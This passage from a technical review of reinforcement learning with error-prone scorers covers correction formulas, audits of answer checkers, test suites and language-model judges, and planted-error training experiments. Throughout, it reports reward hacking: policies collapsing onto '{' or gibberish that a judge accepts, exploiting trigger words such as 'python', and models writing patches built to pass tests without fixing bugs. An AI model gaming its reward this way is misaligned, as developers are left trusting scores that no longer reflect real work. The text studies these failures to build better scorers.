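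In the two rows at J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result for late training, where the remaining error shrinks as 1/t² without false negatives and as 1/t with them. But that result predicts the opposite order, because error shrinks faster when the scorer makes only false positives. The low pass rate is a better explanation. If every problem had a pass rate of 12.8%, J/σ̃ would be 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, the scorer with only false negatives would still lead, but by only about 25%, because its false negatives would leave 73% of groups without a single pass.

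The noisy runs in *Rate or Fate?* all stopped after two passes through the data, so the paper doesn't show that they would eventually catch up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes the gap by training two smaller Qwen2.5 models on grade-school word problems with planted errors. The accuracy gap persisted as the number of rollouts per prompt grew, and the gains from extra rollouts diminished sharply. This counts against treating compute as a substitute for an accurate scorer, but it doesn't quite test the equation. In the equation, more updates compensate for a low J, whereas more rollouts per prompt only make each update less random. False negatives did more damage than false positives in these experiments, which would fit the formula if the models could already solve most of the problems.

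The "rate, not fate" result also requires training without a Kullback–Leibler penalty. With the penalty, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back to the reference copy. A lower J weakens only the reward's pull. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that for any J between 0 and 1, the policy still ends up better than the reference copy but worse than with a perfect scorer, no matter how long training lasts. When J is negative, the penalty keeps the policy's pass rate from falling all the way to zero.

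### Errors that depend on the response

Real scorers don't flip verdicts at random. A test suite that accepts a certain broken program will accept it every time, and a judge that likes confident openings likes them in thousands of responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore write a judge's score as three terms:

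```
judge's score = true quality + bias(response) + noise
```

The bias is the amount a judge adds to or subtracts from a response's score because of features such as length, flattery or self-praise. Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when the average bias in the scores of the policy's responses rises while their average true quality stays flat or falls.

Bias and noise in a scorer affect training differently. Noise is unrelated to any feature of the responses, so its effects cancel over many of them. A bias in favour of self-praise consistently raises the scores of self-praising responses, so the policy becomes more likely to write them.

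The judge's bias also matters more as training succeeds. Once most responses in a group are about equally good, the bias determines more of their ranking, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the resulting advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

Gupta and Joshi found no counterpart to the mean-field theory for errors that the policy can learn to exploit, but a small calculation shows how such errors can defeat a scorer with a high J. Suppose the policy answers 40% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones. Another 1% of responses are wrong answers that begin with a phrase the judge always accepts. As a simple model of training, multiply the probability of each kind of response by e^(s × its average score) and rescale the results to add up to 1, where s measures the amount of training. (Rad and colleagues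 derive an update of this form for a policy that maximises its advantage while a Kullback–Leibler penalty limits each step.)

| Amount of training s | Correct answers | Wrong answers with the phrase | Average training reward | J on current responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1% | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 91% | 6% | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 84% | 16% | 0.83 | −0.20 |
| 20 | 42% | 58% | 0.92 | −0.20 |
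| 30 | 9% | 91% | 0.98 | −0.20 |

The training reward rises throughout, while accuracy rises to about 90% and then collapses. J falls because training removes the ordinary wrong answers first, so most of the remaining wrong answers contain the phrase. Accuracy starts to fall when J falls below zero, so the sign rule still holds at each moment. But a developer who measured J only before training would have seen 0.73 and expected steady learning, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

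The phrase wins because it scores 1.0, while a correct answer averages only 0.8. If the phrase worked half the time, it would score 0.5 and die out. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with planted errors in which the policy ignored a trigger that worked half the time. If the judge had no false negatives, correct answers would also score 1.0 and the phrase could never overtake them in this model. False negatives can therefore make false positives more dangerous. The model probably understates the danger in one respect, because a real policy has to work out each correct answer separately but can use the same phrase on every question, including those it cannot solve.

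Programmatic checks can have a learnable bias too, as did the 15-line program that gave full marks to "Not sure." A flaw in the test suite for a single problem is harder to exploit, because an incorrect program that passes those tests gets no reward on other problems. Whether one trick works across many prompts matters more than whether the scorer is a program or a model.

On open-ended tasks, an experimenter usually cannot observe the true quality term in the three-term formula, and so cannot subtract it to find the bias. Wang and colleagues get around this by adding a known bonus, for instance for self-praise, to an ordinary judge's score. They train on the sum and use the ordinary judge's score as the reference reward. This isolates the added bias, although the ordinary judge has biases of its own.

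Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that a policy can hack a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the true reward, if the two do not rank all policies in the same order. Random errors at fixed rates with a positive J preserve the order, since the expected score is ρ+ plus J times the true pass rate, but a judge with a learnable bias generally changes it. In the same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that enough optimization against a learned reward model leads to over-optimization, where the proxy score keeps rising after the true score has peaked, as in the table above.

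### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, a backward correction can undo their average effect:

```
r̂ = (r̃ − ρ+) / J
```

With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, a pass becomes 1.286 and a fail becomes −0.143. Correct responses then average 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0, as they would with a perfect scorer. Individual rewards are still often wrong, and dividing by a small J magnifies the errors. At J = 0.1, a pass and a fail differ by 10 points.

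Standard GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the mean removes any shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. They also apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training data, corrupt half of the correct answers, and count the reward model's mistakes.

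With Dr. GRPO on grade-school mathematics, the correction added between 2.3 and 6.7 percentage points across two small policies and two reward models. The largest gain, from 52.5% to 59.2%, was with a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

These gains need a cautious reading because the experiments used one pair of error rates for all questions. In Dr. GRPO, the correction therefore multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J. This only strengthens the reward relative to the Kullback–Leibler penalty, without adding information about which responses are right. A developer could do the same by lowering the penalty's weight and adjusting the learning rate.

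The standard GRPO results also suggest considerable chance variation. The backward correction alone should leave GRPO's updates unchanged, yet for one reward model, accuracy was 72.8% with the correction and 76.5% without it. El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the correction also needs the adjusted standard deviation. But if the updates were the same, that 3.7-point difference was chance, and it is larger than the gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points from the full correction.

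Cai and colleagues also developed a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate, ρ−. It gives accepted responses a weight of ρ− and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − ρ−), so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with an error-free scorer. With ρ− = 0.2, correct responses have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong responses have an average weight of −J whatever the false-positive rate, so the update pushes the policy away from them. A developer can estimate ρ− during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of the answers that a rule rejected.

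Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction, when the false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real scorers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Gupta and Joshi add that both corrections must come after GRPO's normalization.

Neither correction suits an answer key whose mistakes match the policy's own. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) built such a key from answers marked wrong by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained, after removing the 16.4% that turned out to be right. When half the labels were wrong, the forward correction and four other modified algorithms did about as well as plain GRPO, and more than 3 points worse on MATH-500 than GRPO with clean labels. Gupta and Joshi note that the forward correction failed even when it had the true error rates.

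Averaging the error rates over all questions hides those where J is negative. Suppose the answer key for one question contains the policy's most common wrong answer, which makes up 40% of its wrong responses. The checker rejects every correct response and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, so J = 1 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4 on this question. If half the questions are like this and the other half have perfect keys, the average rates are ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.5, which give a positive J of 0.3. Both corrections treat an accepted response the same on every question, so they cannot reverse the push towards the wrong answer where J is negative. The developer has to find and correct the wrong keys.

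## Accuracy and cost of checks and judges on fixed sets of responses

To use any of these formulas, a developer needs the scorer's error rates. The usual way to measure them is to collect a fixed set of responses, establish which ones are right, and count how often the scorer's verdict is wrong. This doesn't require training a policy.

### Answer checkers in mathematics

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets that developers use for reinforcement learning, and collected 8,000 model responses to them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people then labelled a sample of 1,000, which included some science questions. Agreement between GPT-4o and the two people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.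 Any mistakes in the reference answers carry over to the labels.

Huang and colleagues ran three popular rule-based checkers on the responses of the strongest answering model. Precision, the share of accepted responses that are right, was about 99% or higher on all four datasets. Recall, the share of right responses that the checker accepts, was lower:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
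|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The Verl checker, which mostly compares strings, has an average recall of 86%, the paper's headline figure. The other two checkers can parse mathematical notation and average 92% and 93% on the four mathematics sets. Of those sets, all three checkers do worst on Skywork-OR1, which is harder. All three also reject roughly half of the correct answers to science questions. A typical mistake is rejecting "45°" when the reference answer is π/4.

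Recall also falls as the answering model gets stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve more of the complex problems, whose answers the rules often misjudge. A checker that is good enough at the start of training may therefore get worse as the model improves.

Gupta and Joshi cite a larger audit from *TinyV*, in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. A figure this high can occur with a recall of 86%, because it is a share of the rejected responses rather than of all the correct ones. If a model gets 80 answers out of 100 right and the checker rejects 14% of those, it rejects about 11 right answers along with all 20 wrong ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes.

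Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers without labels by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of a rewrite must therefore be an error. Four checker settings accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them, both settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library, disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In that library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures.

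These percentages aren't estimates of how many right answers a checker would reject in training, because at least half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, and real models don't vary their answers in those proportions. This mix of rewrites probably also explains why a plain string normaliser ranked first in Xin's test, while a string matcher ranked last in Huang and colleagues'. Xin's test is more useful for finding faults in checkers, and most of the faults it found look easy to fix.

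It also exposed false positives in one checker, which accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. That checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. The average false-positive rate, 16%, does not show this threshold. A policy could hardly exploit the fault, because it would first have to get almost the right answer. The same checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, mostly because it could not parse them. Xin counts these failures separately, but they become false negatives if training gives them zero reward.

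### Programs that accept wrong work

Test suites often err in the other direction, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi trace the early evidence to Liu, Xia and colleagues, who in 2023 enlarged the test suites of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80-fold and found that measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. A 2026 paper, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that the original tests of MBPP, a similar set, accepted 15.3% of the programs that fuller tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong, so the fuller tests also had mistakes.

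For larger programs, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write patches designed to pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch beside the reference fix and counted only those that behaved differently. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which come from real GitHub issues, Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%, averaged over three runs. (Gupta and Joshi quote 28.5% from the first version of the paper. Rajan later found that three of the flagged tasks had passed only with the correct fix.)

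The higher rate overstates the danger somewhat. The attacking model saw part of the reference fix, which a policy would not see, and a patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be a valid fix. The rates are 8.2% and 21.8% if only differences on inputs described in the issue are counted.

Rajan also checked patches that nobody had designed to cheat. Rajan ran 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, all from test-passing attempts used to train an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result on a case the issue described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. The 6.9% figure is probably the more useful one for a developer because it describes what the tests rewarded, although no person checked the reviewer's verdicts.

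Tests can also be too strict. When Rajan had a model write new tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

A program may work exactly as written and still check something other than what its designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which Helff and colleagues asked models for a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the examples were labelled correctly. One trained model listed the labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Formal proof has the same problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman reported 4,833 possible faults in five benchmarks for the proof language Lean, including trivially true statements and unprovable ones. They confirmed 398 of these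 faults mechanically.

Some model-written checkers are more reliable than Rajan's repair tests. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to check proposed counterexamples in algebra and number theory. One of the paper's authors reviewed 177 verdicts, 101 of them acceptances, and traced no error to a faulty checker. That sample could easily miss a fault that affects one acceptance in a hundred. Still, code can test the exact conditions a counterexample must meet, while a bug fix can go wrong in ways that no test covers. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the direction of a scorer's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

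### How accurate judges are

When judges err, they usually accept something they should reject, as the one that Cai and colleagues tested did. Gupta and Joshi also report results from Mahmoud and colleagues, who compared a weak judge's marks on rubric criteria with those of a panel of stronger models. In medicine, the weak judge passed 10.3% of unmet criteria and failed 6.8% of met ones. In science, it passed 19.8% of unmet criteria and failed 4.4% of met ones. Some judges are too strict instead, such as the reward model in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments.

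Some judges accept text that is empty or has nothing to do with the question. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. Huang and colleagues tested 16 judges on 13 kinds of misleading or meaningless text, and the worst judge accepted one kind 77.9% of the time. Larger judges usually accepted less of this text, though a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0% on average, against 1.2% for the general model of the same size.

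The two most robust judges, which Huang and colleagues call discriminative, were trained to output a verdict directly. They accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of misleading text. Huang and colleagues suggest that the text a judge reads can influence the verdict more when the judge reasons first. Reasoning may therefore make a judge more accurate on ordinary responses but easier to fool with unusual ones.

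Judges are also less accurate on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark by Yan and colleagues on which general-purpose models lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, compared with 8 for the best systems. Without a reference answer, a judge often has to solve the problem itself. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge given no reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

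Rubrics break a judgement into smaller questions, but these can be difficult too. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected cases where four models had disagreed about whether a response met a criterion. In the harder half, the models still disagreed after considering each criterion separately, and two reasoning models decided the label. Twelve judges then scored between 55.65% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 84.81% (OpenAI's o3) in balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on met and unmet criteria. Random guessing scores 50%. These scores correspond to J values of 0.11 to 0.70.

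These figures describe only disputed criteria, so a judge would do better on a typical rubric. The top score is also doubtful because o3 was one of the two models that set the labels. People who checked a sample of labels from both halves agreed with 85.0% of them.

A rubric may also reward the wrong thing, as the one for the Oxford question did. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models write rubrics for questions that could not be answered from the supplied evidence. A dishonest answer written to exploit the rubric scored at least as high as an honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric.

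### Panels of judges and shared errors

A developer might hope to cancel out individual mistakes by averaging several judges. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

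```
n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)
```

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the formula gives 9 / 4.13, or the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together.

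A third of Kohli's questions were the ones people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. However, the number of effective votes was almost the same, at 2.0, on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. Weighting the judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Adding judges will therefore do little to correct a bias they share, such as favouring long answers, and a policy could exploit that bias against the whole panel.

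### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The right choice is much less certain than the answers to the tasks so far, which people can mostly agree on. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least 2 points apart.

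The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would do so 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely above chance and the other models were indistinguishable from chance.

The models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

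The human standard is itself unreliable. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so the 77% applies to an unusually clear part of the task. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models could not search the web. More time might raise both scores. But a developer who used such a judge as a scorer today would be training mostly on noise, plus any biases the judge has.

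### Cost, speed, repeatability and inspection

An answer checker needs very little computing power. Xin's audit produced 307,420 verdicts on five machines without graphics processors. Test suites need more because each response must run in its own environment. A judge requires running a language model for every verdict, but a hybrid scorer can reduce this computation by using the judge only when the rules reject a response. In Huang and colleagues' training runs, a hybrid with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge added 25.7% to the training time. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, with a judge of the same size, added 6%. Such a hybrid can only add acceptances, so it keeps all the checker's false positives and adds some of the judge's. On Skywork-OR1, adding the smallest general-purpose judges lowered the Hugging Face checker's precision from 0.99 to about 0.95 and raised its recall from 0.88 to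 between 0.90 and 0.92.

Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, propose replacing most of the judge's work with programs that a language model writes in advance. Their system, PAJAMA, works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 short Python programs, each of which scores responses by one of ten rubrics, such as logical coherence.
2. The system tests the programs on 500 labelled pairs of responses and keeps the best, fewer than twenty.
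3. These programs vote on each new pair, abstaining when their two scores are close, and a statistical model weights the votes.
4. If the result is uncertain, the system can pass the pair to a language-model judge.

Without the last step, the programs chose the preferred response 78.11% of the time across five datasets, compared with 85.72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking. They matched a judge with 13 billion parameters and ran 47.25 times faster. Huang, Qiu and Sala also trained one reward model on the programs' labels and another on labels from a commercial model. The reward model trained on the programs' labels did better on RewardBench, and those labels cost one-fiftieth as much in fees.

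The programs measure features such as shared vocabulary and abrupt endings, which correlate with quality in ordinary responses. A policy could probably learn to score well on those features without writing better responses. Huang, Qiu and Sala found that the programs resisted biased samples about as well as a judge with 7 billion parameters, but resisting a policy that searches for weaknesses is harder.

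Programs are generally more repeatable than judges. The same code usually gives the same verdict on the same response, though Xin had to pin the version of one supporting library because results differed between versions. Judges can change their verdicts for irrelevant reasons. On TASTE, reversing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the configuration of the model that checked for dishonesty, the measured rate of successful exploits rose from 33.3% to 75.6%. Repeatability also has a disadvantage, because a policy can exploit an error that occurs every time.

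Programs are also easier to inspect than judges. Once Xin had noticed the jump at 10,000, the tolerance in the code explained it completely. A developer can then correct the line and rerun the program over old responses at little cost, whereas changing one criterion in a judge's prompt means paying for every verdict again. A judge can produce an explanation for its verdict, but Huang, Qiu and Sala point out that this may not be the real reason. Rajan shows the value of running code where possible. A judge was used to predict whether a new test would catch a particular wrong patch. Of the 61 "yes" verdicts that could be checked by running the code, 31 were correct.

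### Responses that a fixed set does not contain

A fixed set holds the responses of particular models at one moment, but a policy's responses change throughout training. A fixed set can also be too small to reveal a judge's rare errors. If a judge wrongly accepts a phrase that appears in one response in 10,000, a set of 8,000 responses has a 45% chance of not containing it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run sampled about 5.3 million responses, in which the phrase would appear about 530 times even if the policy never learned to use it more often.

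The policy also becomes more capable. Zhou and colleagues tested a judge that had no reference answer and found that the share of wrong responses it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how far fixed sets understate the errors a policy can exploit. Rajan's results with two attackers suggest that the understatement could be large for test suites as well, since the share of tasks with an accepted wrong patch more than doubled from one attacker to the other on the same tests.

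A judge can become more accurate on a fixed set of responses and also easier to manipulate. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But the rate at which it accepted wrong answers with a misleading opening also rose, from 21.7% to 35.0%, and a policy later trained with it as the reward function learned to exploit it.

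## Training experiments on tasks with a known right answer

An experimenter can find out how a scorer's errors affect training by training the same policy on the same questions several times, changing only the scorer, and comparing the results. When the questions have known answers, a trusted grader can also track the policy's actual performance.

### Rules alone and rules backed by a judge

Huang and colleagues made this comparison with scorers whose static accuracy they had already measured. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight base model, on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. Each training step used 1,024 problems with eight responses per problem, and a run took about three days on 32 data-centre GPUs. One run used only Hugging Face's rule-based checker as the scorer. The others used hybrid scorers, in which a small judge reviewed the responses that the checker rejected.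 The team repeated most of the comparison on Skywork-OR1, a harder mathematics set, and on general science questions.

| Scorer | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules + untrained judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules + general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules + R1-Distill-Verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

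The two mathematics columns give the average accuracy on six benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint. The science column gives the accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. All three judges have 1.5 billion parameters and reason before giving a verdict. The untrained judge is a general reasoning model not fine-tuned for grading. Other researchers had fine-tuned general-verifier for grading, and Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier by fine-tuning the untrained judge.

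Adding the untrained judge as a backup to the rules raised accuracy on all six benchmarks, by 0.3 to 5.1 points, and increased training time by about a quarter. Training longer with the rules alone did not reach the same accuracy. In science, where the rules reject about half of the right answers, general-verifier raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 3.6 points, which is only about seven of the benchmark's 198 questions.

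R1-Distill-Verifier graded fixed responses more accurately than the untrained judge did, but it worked less well as a reward function in training. For about 450 iterations, its training reward tracked the reference reward, which GPT-4o assigned by grading responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. Then the training reward rose sharply, the reference reward fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{", or with long stretches of gibberish, and the judge accepted both. The table overstates how well this judge did on mathematics because it shows the best checkpoint rather than the collapsed policy at the end. The two rewards had diverged by iteration 400 on Skywork-OR1, and after about 200 iterations in science.

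Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B, a judge that outputs its verdict directly. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference reward throughout. The final policy scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 20.4% for the policy trained with the untrained judge. The researchers offer two explanations for the judge's resistance to misleading responses. One is that it has no reasoning step for such responses to influence. The other is that training on verdicts alone may teach a judge to ignore surface features, while training it to write whole analyses may cause it to pick up irrelevant cues.

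Both explanations are conjectures, because no run changed only the form of the verdict. xVerify-3B has twice as many parameters as the judge that failed, and a different team trained it on different data. General-verifier also doesn't fit either explanation neatly. It reasons before giving a verdict, and in static tests it accepted 28.5% of wrong answers that came with a misleading explanation, but Huang and colleagues found no sign that the policy exploited it in any of the three runs.

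It is also unclear why the policy did not learn to exploit the untrained judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak, but outputting "{" takes no skill. In static tests, the untrained judge accepted empty symbols nearly as often as the fine-tuned one (23.6% against 29.5%) and gibberish about twice as often (20.8% against 10.6%). Chance may be part of the explanation. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy against a judge with ten random seeds. Five runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. Huang and colleagues' comparison has only one run per scorer, so a run without hacking may only mean that the policy never happened to find the exploit.

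Static accuracy is still a rough guide to how useful a judge is in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, Yan and colleagues found that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Among good judges, higher accuracy seems to help little. General-verifier accepted 86% of the right answers that the rules had rejected and the untrained judge accepted 49%, but the policies trained with them ended 0.3 points apart.

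*TinyV* reports a similar gain with only 6% more time per step. Its hybrid scorer uses a judge of the same size that outputs "True" or "False" without reasoning. Adding the judge raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics.

Most of that gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the same team assembled from questions whose answers the rules tend to grade incorrectly. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points. The team also picked training questions on which the rules made mistakes, so a developer with ordinary data will probably see a smaller gain. A version of the judge that reasoned before judging produced policies of about the same quality, but training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. Those policies didn't collapse, which is a little more evidence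 that a judge's reasoning alone doesn't cause collapse.

### Planted errors

Real scorers make many kinds of mistake at once. To study them separately, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced one kind at a time into an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Software generated new problems for every training step, and exact arithmetic supplied the reference reward. They trained two base models for 500 steps with four responses per problem, then measured how often a single response to a new problem was right.

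| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
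| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the theory predicts for a scorer with a positive J (0.5 in both random rows). But when the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers, the model was still 13.5 points short at the end of training, and a developer with a fixed budget would be left with that shortfall. False negatives hurt OLMo more than false positives did, the reverse of what Rad and colleagues saw on programming problems. The pass rate may explain the difference, since false negatives do more harm once it exceeds 50%, as it probably did for much of OLMo's training.

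A policy can learn to avoid a consistent false negative. With the checker that rejected the formula marker, the models stopped using the marker. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words, which confused the language detector. In both cases learning started more slowly but then proceeded.

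The consistent false positives did lasting harm. When the checker allowed a margin of error, the policy learned to give approximate answers, and by about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer. In almost every group, all the responses then passed, so learning stopped. When the word "Certainly" triggered the false positives, responses opened with it and then mostly did the sum correctly. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote Python-like code and made up the program's output.

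Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between these two words by a trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that a perfect scorer would have given to the responses containing the trigger:

```
C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain trigger t
```

Suppose that in a group of four responses, one is right, one is wrong but contains the trigger, and two are wrong without it. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the update reinforces the trigger as strongly as the right answer. A perfect scorer would have given the response with the trigger an advantage of −0.58. If the trigger is in the right response instead, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the same as a perfect scorer would give. In that case, the trigger spreads along with right answers and does no damage until nearly every response contains it. Learning then stops, but the policy keeps the skill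 it has gained.

The other factor is how often the trigger appears before training. To test both, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
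| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" has almost the same conditional advantage, but it was rarer and the policy stopped using it. Both phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus.

A rare and unhelpful phrase disappears during training even though the checker gave it full reward every time. The simple model of training used earlier doesn't predict this, because in that model a response with full reward never becomes less common relative to right answers. A likely reason is that each update reinforces a response's whole style. Right answers were more common at the start and usually came without the phrase, so the style that spread didn't include it. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of responses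 before training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

The initial frequency also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw did not harm it. The trigger's reliability also matters. When the "python" trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely.

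A scorer's error rate before training poorly predicted how well the trained policies would perform. Egashira and colleagues halved one checker's margin of error so that it accepted only overestimates, or only underestimates. The modified checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policies trained with it ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed them in one direction.

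Substituting a perfect scorer on every tenth step meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

The flaws in a real test suite are harder for a policy to exploit than the word "Certainly", because a wrong program that passes one task's tests is useless on the next task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether such flaws damage training. Rajan had proposed this experiment as the next step after auditing the suites.

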